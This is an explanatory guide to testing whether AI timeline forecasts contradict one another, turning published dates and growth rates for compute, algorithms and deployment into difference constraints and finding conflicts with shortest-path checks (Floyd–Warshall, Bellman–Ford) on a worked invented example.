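# How to check whether AI forecast dates are consistent with one another

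## What it means for two forecast dates to contradict each other

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly predict dates, such as the year in which a company will train a model of a given size, a system will do all the work of a programmer, or most firms will use such systems. Forecasters call these dates AI timelines. The forecast events depend on each other, because a firm cannot use a system that nobody has built, and a developer may need a certain amount of computing power to build it. So a set of dates can be impossible together even though each looks reasonable alone. You can check for this with some arithmetic, without taking a view on who is right about AI.

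Three statements are enough to see how it works:

- A system with a given capability exists by 2028.
- The system is in wide use by 2029.
- At least two years pass between its first existence and its wide use.

These statements are consistent, even though 2028 and 2029 are one year apart and the last statement requires a gap of at least two, because "by 2028" gives only a latest date. If every year means 1 January of that year, S is the date of the system and U is the date of wide use, the statements become S ≤ 2028, U ≤ 2029 and U − S ≥ 2. A system on 1 January 2027 and wide use on 1 January 2029 satisfy all three.

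If we also assume that the system will not exist before 2028 (S ≥ 2028), wide use comes in 2030 at the earliest. That is a year after the forecast's deadline of 2029, so no choice of dates works any more.

The conflict remains without "the system exists by 2028". It comes from combining "wide use by 2029", "at least two years" and "not before 2028". Any two of these are compatible, so someone who compares the statements two at a time will find nothing wrong. A person can check a handful of statements by hand, but for forty a computer does it, using a shortest-path calculation on a network of the dates.

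Whether forecasts contradict each other also depends on which point in the year a bare year refers to. If "by 2029" means by the end of 2029 and "not before 2028" allows the first moment of 2028, the four statements are only just consistent. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had to choose a reading when it charted its own old forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so "2030" becomes 2030.5.

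### Milestones, gaps, bounds and medians

A milestone is a dated event with a stated criterion for when it has happened. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the milestone Automated Coder as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people do. Without a criterion, "AI that codes" could be read as something that happened years ago or something that will never happen.

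A gap is the time between two milestones. A stated range has two bounds, a "not before" date and a "not after" date. A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks a milestone is 50% likely to have happened.

A forecast may come in any of these forms, and sometimes the person asking chooses which. In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked half its participants for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. It asked the other half how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

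A median forecast date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later or never, so it should not be treated as a bound. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, as of February 2026. Recording this as "AGI not after 2033" would rule out an outcome they considered as likely as not. Forecasts given as probabilities therefore need a different consistency test from forecasts given as bounds.

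Medians also get confused with the most likely year, which is a different number whenever the probabilities are lopsided. Several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast, and some of them had compared the year that the group once thought most likely with a newer median. As the AI Futures Project replied, the change looks different if one compares medians with medians: Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had AGI at 2028 in April 2025 and at December 2030 in January 2026. (Those dates are themselves old by now. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update by the group from November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".)

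### Contradiction, disagreement, definition, error

Dates can seem to clash for quite different reasons, and only a source that contradicts itself has made a mistake in logic.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a small contradiction. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and this note by Thomas Kwa forecasts when AI will do nearly all of AI research and development (R&D). It gives the median as late 2032 near the top and mid-2032 further down, which cannot both be right. The contradiction matters little because Kwa says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

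The best-known apparent contradiction is harder to judge. AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and also when all occupations would be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 50% dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and calls the difference surprising. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the gap remained in the newest round, with answers from December 2024. The dates were 2042 and 2098, and the researchers still say the reason is unclear.

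80,000 Hours objects that occupations are bundles of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. The date for all occupations should then not be decades later than the date for all tasks. It also suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people will keep for themselves, but the question included an instruction to ignore any advantage that being human gives in a job. The gap could also be explained if "all occupations" included the time the economy takes to adopt the machines, which is how Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The wording that AI Impacts gives counts against this reading, because it is about when machines *could be built* to do the work.

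This looks like a real contradiction between averages. The 2023 figure for tasks is based on 1,714 answers and the figure for occupations on 774, but those totals don't show whether any single researcher believed both figures. AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the questions as two framings of one thing and merged them, which gave a 50% date of 2073.

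Two sources can disagree without either contradicting itself, and their dates are inconsistent only for a reader who wants to believe both. For example, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland built the same model and use the same definition of AGI, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

Larger groups can differ in the same way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve but have similar views of what that improvement would mean for jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

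A forecaster who changes his mind does not contradict himself either. In 2021, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060, and in April 2025 it was 2031. A table that leaves out when each forecast was made can make these two dates look contradictory.

Forecast dates that seem to conflict often refer to different milestones. In a review for the think tank RAND that was mostly drafted by language models, then checked and revised by people, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when common products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues warn that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still make very different forecasts.

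Their own review changes its definition of "high-level machine intelligence". The summary uses the term for machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter uses it for systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a good deal easier to achieve.

Finally, a set of dates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Tom Davidson's 2023 economic model computes a date for AGI from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. With his settings it gave 2040, which followed correctly from his assumptions. But both inputs then grew faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

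### Why AI dates depend on one another

Like Davidson, many forecasters get a capability date by forecasting its inputs and converting them. METR's note is a readable example because its model has only eight parameters. Kwa multiplies computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", and assumes that the automated share of AI R&D rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute. He assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithmic efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year. The model reaches 99% automation in about 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as basically educated guesses.

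Someone who forecasts 2032 on these grounds must also accept the growth rates. If the same person predicts elsewhere that limited chip supply will stop the growth of computing power in 2027, they must change the capability date.

A forecast date can move a lot when its assumptions change. Researchers measure AI progress partly by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated this to tasks that take a person a month. If the horizon takes twice as long to double, the month-long task arrives 4.8 years later; if today's horizon is half of what the researchers measured, the delay is 0.6 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of computing power. It then uses OpenAI's spending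 forecasts, under which growth slows from about 2028, so the later milestones arrive later.

Algorithmic progress also depends on AI capabilities, because AI systems now do part of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If these figures are even roughly right, a forecast of algorithmic progress already includes a forecast of AI capabilities, so a forecaster cannot change either date without changing the other.

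Deployment dates depend on capability dates in a simpler way, because nobody can use a system before it exists. The order is fixed, but people disagree about the length of the gap. Sarma and colleagues compare two precedents. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The comparison is a bit unfair, since signing up for a chatbot takes much less work than rebuilding a factory around a new technology. But it shows how widely people who agree on everything else can differ about the gap.

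### Separate forecasts in one table

Forecasters mostly work out these dates separately, even though the dates are closely linked. In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) collected the influential forecasts of the time for the research group Epoch AI. They divided them into model-based forecasts, which are the output of an explicit model, and judgment-based ones, in which a person or group simply gives probabilities, and listed both kinds in one table.

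The first part includes Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a human brain and when somebody could afford it. Its median is 2052. The second part includes a forecast of 2043 from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, and Cotra's personal forecast of 2040. Her forecast is twelve years earlier than her model's, partly because she had since lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI.

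The reviewers acknowledge these problems. The forecasts define their targets differently, and Samotsvety's target, a system that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, is some way from an economic transformation. Judgment-based forecasters may also have used the models as inputs, so agreement between the judgment-based and model-based forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the numbers also come from curve-fitting. Holden Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk, had given about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The reviewers fitted a curve through those two points, and their table now lists him at 24% by 2030. Because that 24% comes from the reviewers' curve, a conflict between it and another of Karnofsky's forecasts would not show that he had contradicted himself.

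The numbers in that review are out of date, but forecasters still work in these two ways. Kwa's date comes from a simulation, while the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* come from a panel of people surveyed in April and May 2026. Lifland uses both methods and keeps the results separate. In December 2025 his model gave late 2030 for Automated Coder, and his own estimate, which allowed for what the model might have missed, was mid-2032. If the two dates are quoted without their labels, he seems to contradict himself.

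### What a contradiction settles

If a set of dates fails the test, at least one of the conflicting statements is false, but arithmetic alone can't show which. In the opening example, the forecaster could resolve the conflict by moving the system's arrival before 2028, moving wide use past 2029, or shortening the two-year gap between them. Choosing among these requires knowledge of the world. A reader who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, will probably give up wide use by 2029, and one who expects it to spread quickly, as ChatGPT did, will shorten the gap.

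Passing the test means only that some assignment of dates satisfies every written statement. The researcher's forecast of AGI by 2030 and the economist's forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 pass together, because neither sets an upper limit on the gap between AGI and that effect. If we add the statement that AGI will have a major effect on jobs within five years, the effect must come by 2035, ten years before the economist's earliest date, so the set fails. People who immediately find the two forecasts absurd together are usually assuming such a limit, but the test can't account for it until they state it.

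## Turning forecasts about compute, algorithms and deployment into constraints

A test can only use limits and other forecast statements that have been written down explicitly. Nearly all of them can be written as difference constraints of the form T_j − T_i ≤ c, where T_i and T_j are the dates of two milestones and c is a number of years. This means that milestone j comes at most c years after milestone i. A negative c can express "at least". For example, if wide use (at date U) comes at least two years after the system (at date S), then S − U ≤ −2.

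*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) shows how a computer can reason with such statements, with planning and the understanding of everyday language as intended applications. A set of milestones joined by difference constraints, with one allowed range per pair, is called a simple temporal network.

### From a sentence to a constraint

To turn published forecasts into a network:

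1. Fix a zero date and count all times in years from it.
2. Write down each milestone with the criterion for when it has happened.
3. Record who made each statement, when, and with what probability.
4. Rewrite each statement as one or two difference constraints.
5. Mark each constraint as logical, measured or judged.

You need the zero date because a difference constraint always involves two dates. Dechter and colleagues add an artificial time point, the "beginning of the world", and treat every calendar date as a gap from it. If the zero date Z is 1 January 2027, "not after mid-2028" becomes T − Z ≤ 1.5, and mid-2025 is at −1.5. Any other zero date would work if you use it throughout.

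The criterion usually takes more work to specify. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will have automated months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. The date is easy to write as T − Z ≤ 1.5, but the forecast doesn't specify how many months a project takes or how often the system has to succeed. The required success rate alone can move the date. METR's usual time horizon uses 50% success, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chart for 80%. Systems reach any given project length later on the stricter measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the two horizons double equally fast, so a stricter criterion would delay every such date by about the same amount.

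The mid-2028 forecast also has no stated probability, so leaving that field empty is better than assuming 50% or 100%.

Measurements need a date as much as forecasts do. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the computing power of the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's undated summary of its findings, which is presumably older, puts it at about 700,000.

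A range gives two constraints. One of the commuters needs 30 to 40 minutes by car, so he arrives at most 40 minutes after he leaves (arrival − departure ≤ 40) and at least 30 minutes after (departure − arrival ≤ −30). A phrase like "by 2029" gives only one constraint. If you add a "not before" date because nobody expects the event tomorrow, that date is your own forecast, and you should record it under your own name.

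Some constraints are logical and follow from what the words mean. For example, nobody can deploy a system before it exists. Others are measured and rest on data, such as Epoch AI's finding that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. The rest are judgements. Many forecasts combine measurement and judgement, because the forecaster measures a past trend and then judges that it will continue.

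### From a growth rate to a number of years

Forecasts about compute and algorithms often come as growth rates, which you have to convert into gaps. If a quantity grows by a factor g every year, it grows by g^t in t years. Setting this equal to the required factor and taking logarithms gives

years = ln(required factor) / ln(yearly factor).

At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes ln 100 / ln 5, or about 2.9 years. Faster growth shortens the gap, so the upper end of a range of growth rates sets the "not before" bound.

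Confusing the units of growth rates causes many mistakes. Epoch AI expresses the same trend as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Tadepalli uses log points, in which 0.92 a year means a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5. Reading 0.92 as 92% growth gives a factor of 1.92, so a tenfold gain appears to take 3.5 years instead of 2.5.

Two rates in the same unit may still measure different things. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares the efficiency of training an image classifier, which doubled every 16 months (roughly 1.7× a year), with the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, which fell more than 280-fold in about two years (roughly 17× a year). The first rate measures algorithmic progress on one vision task and the second measures what users pay, so they don't belong in one range.

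### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at 4× a year and 2.6 years at 6× a year. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year since 2010.

The interval depends heavily on how much data is used to estimate it. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI estimated growth from 2010 to May 2024 at 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only the data since February 2022, it got 4.4×, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. At the ends of that interval, a hundredfold increase takes 1.9 or 11.4 years, a range that barely constrains a forecast.

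Compute growth may slow even if its past rate is known precisely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top companies have been taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, and once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. At 2.5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

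### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to quantify. Researchers usually define its growth as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then estimates the effect of compute from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models within a family share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

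That figure depends heavily on the choice of model family. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4×, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which means no progress, to 50×. When Ho and colleagues follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9×.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho has since given a personal best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one, and says his numbers might differ from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6× when data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli averages four estimates,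 with half the weight on the compute needed to run a model, and gets 2.5×.

| Source | What the rate covers | Yearly factor | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of running and training estimates | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 2.5 (1.1–5.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 (0.6 to never) |
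| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 (0.6–3.3) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60 | 0.6–0.8 |

Some of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, but finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. The rate could therefore be high for catching up and still be low at the frontier. The catch-up rate is probably the wrong one to use when forecasting the date of a capability that no system has yet.

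### An invented example

The following network is invented, though its numbers are close to the published ones. Time is in years from 1 January 2027, and there are three milestones:

- C: a developer completes a training run of 5×10^28 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic).
- A: a system exists that takes a run of the same size as C, with algorithms ten times as efficient as those C used.
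- D: the system is in wide deployment, say in daily use at half of all large companies.

The forecaster puts C between 1 and 2, which means during 2028. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and this example uses mid-2025 as its date. C is a hundred times larger and comes 2.5 to 3.5 years later, so training compute would have to grow 6.3 times a year to reach it at the start of 2028, or 3.7 times a year to reach it at the end. This range is slightly wider than Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6.

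A follows C by 1 year if algorithmic growth is 10x a year, and by 2.1 years if it is 3x a year. Published estimates span a wider range. Tadepalli's average, for example, would put A about 2.5 years after C.

D follows A by 1 to 3 years, and the forecaster also expects D no later than 2.5, which is mid-2029.

| Statement | Difference constraints | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| C comes between 1 and 2 | C − Z ≤ 2 and Z − C ≤ −1 | Measured trend, judged to continue |
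| A follows C by 1 to 2.1 years | A − C ≤ 2.1 and C − A ≤ −1 | Judged, from disputed measurements |
| D follows A by 1 to 3 years | D − A ≤ 3 and A − D ≤ −1 | Judged |
| D comes no later than 2.5 | D − Z ≤ 2.5 | Judged |

D logically cannot come before A, but the one-year minimum is a judgement. A reader who rejects the minimum must still accept A − D ≤ 0.

### Prerequisites

Difference constraints work well for prerequisites because a milestone comes no earlier than each thing it needs, and you can write one constraint for each prerequisite, however many there are. Suppose a training run that finishes at date C needs a new data centre, ready at date G, and a delivery of chips, arriving at date H. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, so for a three-month run, with dates in years, the constraints are G −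 C ≤ −0.25 and H − C ≤ −0.25.

Such constraints can apply to past events. If C has to finish by 2 and the run takes three months, the data centre must be ready by 1.75. If construction takes at least 2.1 years, it must have started by −0.35, or late August 2026. Evidence that no suitable site was under construction by then would be a reason to doubt the forecast for C.

Prerequisites give only "not before" bounds. If a forecaster says that the run finishes exactly three months after the last prerequisite is ready, the latest date for C depends on whether the chips or the building come last. One range per pair of milestones cannot represent this either/or condition, or any forecast with alternative routes to a milestone.

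### Effective compute

The gap between C and A is simple to calculate only because A takes a run of the same size as C. Suppose A instead needed ten times C's effective compute, from any mix of larger runs and better algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and A follows C after about ten months. If only algorithmic efficiency grows, A follows C after 2.1 years.

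In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate annual growth in effective compute by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding the result down to 10×. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors compound.

The harder problem in a network of dates is that several milestones can depend on the same uncertain rate. Suppose system E needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the mid-2025 run, while C still needs 100 times that run's plain compute. If compute grows by a steady factor of 4 to 6 a year and efficiency by a steady factor of 3 to 10 a year, C takes 2.6 to 3.3 years from mid-2025 and E takes 1.7 to 2.8 years.

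With any single rate of compute growth, E comes at least two months before C. But if you enter the times to C and E as two separate ranges, the network allows E to come up to 0.2 years after C. This combines the shortest time to C, 2.6 years, which requires compute to grow sixfold a year, with the longest time to E, 2.8 years, which requires it to grow only fourfold. The network would therefore accept a forecast that E will come after C, even though that forecast contradicts these growth rates.

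Separate ranges include every combination the underlying forecasts allow, and some they don't, so if the ranges conflict, the forecasts conflict too.

To catch the other contradictions, you need a more general method. If you fix a date and ask whether E can happen by then, the unknowns are the logarithms of the growth in hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency up to that date, and their sum must be at least ln 1,000. This constraint is linear, so linear programming can handle it, even though it involves a sum of three unknowns rather than a difference between two. If the date is also unknown, it multiplies the unknown growth rates, so you need to either use nonlinear programming or repeat the linear test for one date after another.

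Even this assumes that compute and algorithms improve independently, and they may not. Ho's post for Epoch AI describes an experiment in which switching from an older type of network to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates of 1.5× a year for algorithmic progress at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. If these results hold for today's much larger runs, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. Ho and colleagues assume that scale doesn't affect algorithmic progress, because they lacked the data to test it.

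### Counting the same evidence twice

Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. This improvement is one of the reasons training compute has grown fivefold a year, so multiplying the two rates would count it twice. The product, about 7.5× a year, would wrongly bring the hundredfold run forward by almost seven months.

Capability dates often assume a compute forecast in the same way. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from algorithms and the rest from compute. A date extrapolated from time horizons therefore assumes that compute keeps growing, so it is weak evidence for a separate date based on compute growth. It helps to note this assumption next to the constraint.

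Counting the same delay twice can make a consistency test report a false contradiction, although stating the same constraint twice has no effect. Suppose a forecaster allows three years from when a system first exists to when it is widely used, including 2.1 years to build data centres for it. Someone then adds "data centres ready" as a milestone in between, but still allows the full three years from that milestone to wide use. The total gap is now 5.1 years, so the test may reject a deployment date that is consistent with the forecaster's original estimates.

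Growth rates can also look better supported than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and calls their sources independent. But one estimate is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who may well have known Epoch AI's figure when he made it.

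## Finding contradictions with a shortest-path check

You can test any number of difference constraints at once by drawing them as a graph of one-way links, some with negative lengths, and looking for a loop whose total length is below zero. If there is one, the dates contradict each other, and the links in that loop represent the statements that conflict.

Dechter and colleagues worked this out for reasoning about time. AI planning programs already used a similar structure, Dean and McDermott's "time map", but without the mathematics. The central theorem is older still and is not specific to dates. Dechter and colleagues credit it to Shostak (1981), who wrote about deciding linear inequalities; Liao and Wong (1983), who wanted to compact the layout of computer chips; and Leiserson and Saxe (1983), who studied a type of linear programming problem.

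### The distance graph

The distance graph has one point for each milestone and one for the zero date Z. For each constraint T_j − T_i ≤ c, you draw an arrow of length c from i to j. The length is usually positive for a "not after" bound or a maximum gap, but it is negative for a minimum gap, where the arrow runs from the later milestone to the earlier one. For example, A − D ≤ −1 becomes an arrow of length −1 from D to A.

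The invented example has seven arrows. Times are in years from 1 January 2027. C is the large training run, A is the system with algorithms ten times as efficient, and D is wide deployment.

| Bound | Arrow | Length |
|---|---|---|
| C no later than 2 | Z → C | 2 |
| C no earlier than 1 | C → Z | −1 |
| A at most 2.1 years after C | C → A | 2.1 |
| A at least 1 year after C | A → C | −1 |
| D at most 3 years after A | A → D | 3 |
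| D at least 1 year after A | D → A | −1 |
| D no later than 2.5 | Z → D | 2.5 |

A path through the graph combines several constraints into one. The path from Z to C to A has length 2 + 2.1 = 4.1, so A comes no later than 4.1. The path from Z to D to A has length 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so A comes no later than 1.5. Both bounds follow from the forecasts, but the shorter path gives the stricter one, so the test uses shortest paths.

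### The theorem and its proof

A negative cycle is a path that returns to its starting point and whose edge lengths add up to less than zero. By the theorem, a simple temporal network is consistent if and only if its distance graph has no negative cycle.

Suppose first that there is a negative cycle. Each arrow on it stands for a constraint T_j − T_i ≤ c. When we add these constraints together, every date appears on the left-hand side once with a plus sign, from the arrow that arrives at it, and once with a minus sign, from the arrow that leaves it, so the left-hand side is zero whatever the dates are. The right-hand side is the length of the cycle, which is negative. No choice of dates can satisfy all the constraints, because zero would have to be at most a negative number. Planken (2007) explains in *Temporal Reasoning Problems and Algorithms for Solving Them* that an event would have to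 happen before itself.

If there is no negative cycle, going round a cycle never shortens a path, so there is a shortest path from Z to each milestone. Let d(i) be the length of the shortest path to milestone i, and use d(i) as the milestone's date. To see that these dates satisfy every constraint, take any arrow from i to j with length c. The shortest path to i followed by this arrow is a path to j of length d(i) + c. The shortest path to j can't be longer than that, so d(j) ≤ d(i) + c. This is the same as d(j) − d(i) ≤ c, which is the arrow's constraint.

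You can try this on the example by moving the deadline for D from 2.5 to 3.5. The shortest distances from Z are then 1.5 for C, 2.5 for A and 3.5 for D. In calendar terms, the developer completes the run in mid-2028, the system follows in mid-2029 and wide deployment comes in mid-2030. These dates satisfy all seven bounds.

The proof has a small gap when a milestone has no latest date, because there may be no path to it from Z. This is common, since many people forecast only that something won't happen before a certain year. The fix is to add an extra starting point with an arrow of length zero to every other point, and to measure distances from there. No arrow leads back to the extra point, so it can't create a cycle. Subtracting Z's distance from all the others then turns them into dates.

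### The clash in the example

With the original deadline of 2.5, the graph has only four cycles that don't visit a point twice. Three of them go back and forth between two points: Z and C (length 1), C and A (1.1), and A and D (2). These compare the two ends of a single range, so they could be negative only if somebody had written down a range with its ends reversed. The remaining cycle passes through all four points:

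Z → D → A → C → Z: 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

The forecasts therefore contradict each other by half a year. The developer completes the run no earlier than the start of 2028, the system comes at least a year later, and wide deployment comes at least a year after that, so no earlier than the start of 2030. But the forecaster expects wide deployment by mid-2029.

The four bounds at fault are:

- D comes no later than 2.5.
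- D comes at least one year after A.
- A comes at least one year after C.
- C comes no earlier than 1.

The contradiction depends only on the four bounds on the cycle. The graph has no other negative cycle, so removing any one of these four bounds makes the network consistent. Without "C comes no earlier than 1", for instance, the dates 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would satisfy all the other bounds. Deleting the three bounds outside the cycle, or replacing each with a hundred years, would leave the cycle's length at −0.5.

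This helps show which disagreements about AI are relevant. The forecaster's range of 1 to 2.1 years between C and A came from algorithmic progress of 10× or 3× a year. Only the one-year minimum is on the cycle, so it matters here whether progress might be faster than 10×, but not whether it might be slower than 3×. Even MIRI's highest estimate of 60× a year isn't quite enough to remove the contradiction. At that rate a tenfold gain takes 0.56 years, and the cycle is still negative by about three weeks.

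A cycle of length exactly zero is allowed, but it fixes the time between the milestones on it. If the deadline for D were 3, the run would have to finish at exactly 1, the system exist at exactly 2 and wide deployment come at exactly 3. Hunsberger (2004), in *Quantitative Temporal Reasoning in Planning Problems*, calls such milestones rigidly connected. The forecast's wording matters in this case, because "by 1 January 2030" would be consistent while "before 1 January 2030" would not.

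Computers can also get this case wrong, since they store most decimal fractions only approximately and may turn a zero into a tiny negative number. You can avoid this by using whole units, such as tenths of a year in the example.

### The Floyd–Warshall algorithm

Listing the cycles by hand works for four points, but ten points with arrows in both directions between every pair have more than a million cycles. Shortest-path algorithms can check whether any cycle is negative without listing them.

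The Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes the shortest distance between every pair of points. You start with a table in which the entry d(i,j) is the length of the arrow from i to j. The entry is zero if i and j are the same point, and infinite if there is no arrow. Then you pick a point k and, for every pair i and j, apply the update

d(i,j) ← min(d(i,j), d(i,k) + d(k,j)).

If going from i to j through k is shorter, you record the shorter length. You repeat this until every point has been used as k. With n points, there are n choices for each of i, j and k, so the algorithm makes n³ updates.

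A negative entry on the diagonal, where i and j are the same, means that some path leads from a point back to itself with a negative length. The forecasts are then contradictory. In the example, if Z, C and A take their turns as k in that order, the table becomes:

| From | to Z | to C | to A | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
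| D | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

The −0.5 in the last row shows the contradiction. It is the sum of the length of the arrow from D to A, which is −1, and the length of the shortest path from A back to D, which runs through C and Z and is 0.5.

The check should stop as soon as a negative entry appears on the diagonal. Once a negative cycle exists, there is no shortest distance, since another lap always makes the path shorter. If you continue and let D take its turn as k, the update goes round the cycle twice and D's own entry falls to −1, which a reader might take to mean that the forecasts clash by a whole year.

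A milestone can have a negative entry without being part of the contradiction, because the path may leave the milestone, go round a negative cycle elsewhere, and come back.

### The Bellman–Ford algorithm

To find the statements that clash, it is easier to use the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which keeps one distance per point. cp-algorithms' *Finding a negative cycle in the graph*, a programming reference, gives a version that needs no particular starting point:

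1. Set the distance of every point to zero.
2. Go through all the arrows. If an arrow from i to j with length c makes d(i) + c smaller than d(j), lower d(j) to d(i) + c and record i as the predecessor of j.
3. Repeat step 2 until you have made n passes, where n is the number of points including Z.
4. If the last pass changed nothing, the network is consistent. Otherwise, take a point whose distance changed in that pass and go back through n predecessors. Then keep going back until you return to the same point. The points you visit on this last stretch form a negative cycle.

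The algorithm makes n passes because a path that never repeats a point has at most n − 1 arrows. If no cycle is negative, n − 1 passes are enough to find the shortest paths, so a change in pass n means a negative cycle keeps lowering the distances. In step 4, you go back n predecessors before recording anything because the point you start from may be connected to the cycle but not on it.

In the example, with the arrows in the order of the first table, the distances develop like this:

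| After pass | Z | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A's distance still decreases in pass 4, so there is a contradiction. A's predecessor is D, D's is Z, Z's is C, and C's is A. Reading these backwards gives the cycle Z → D → A → C → Z.

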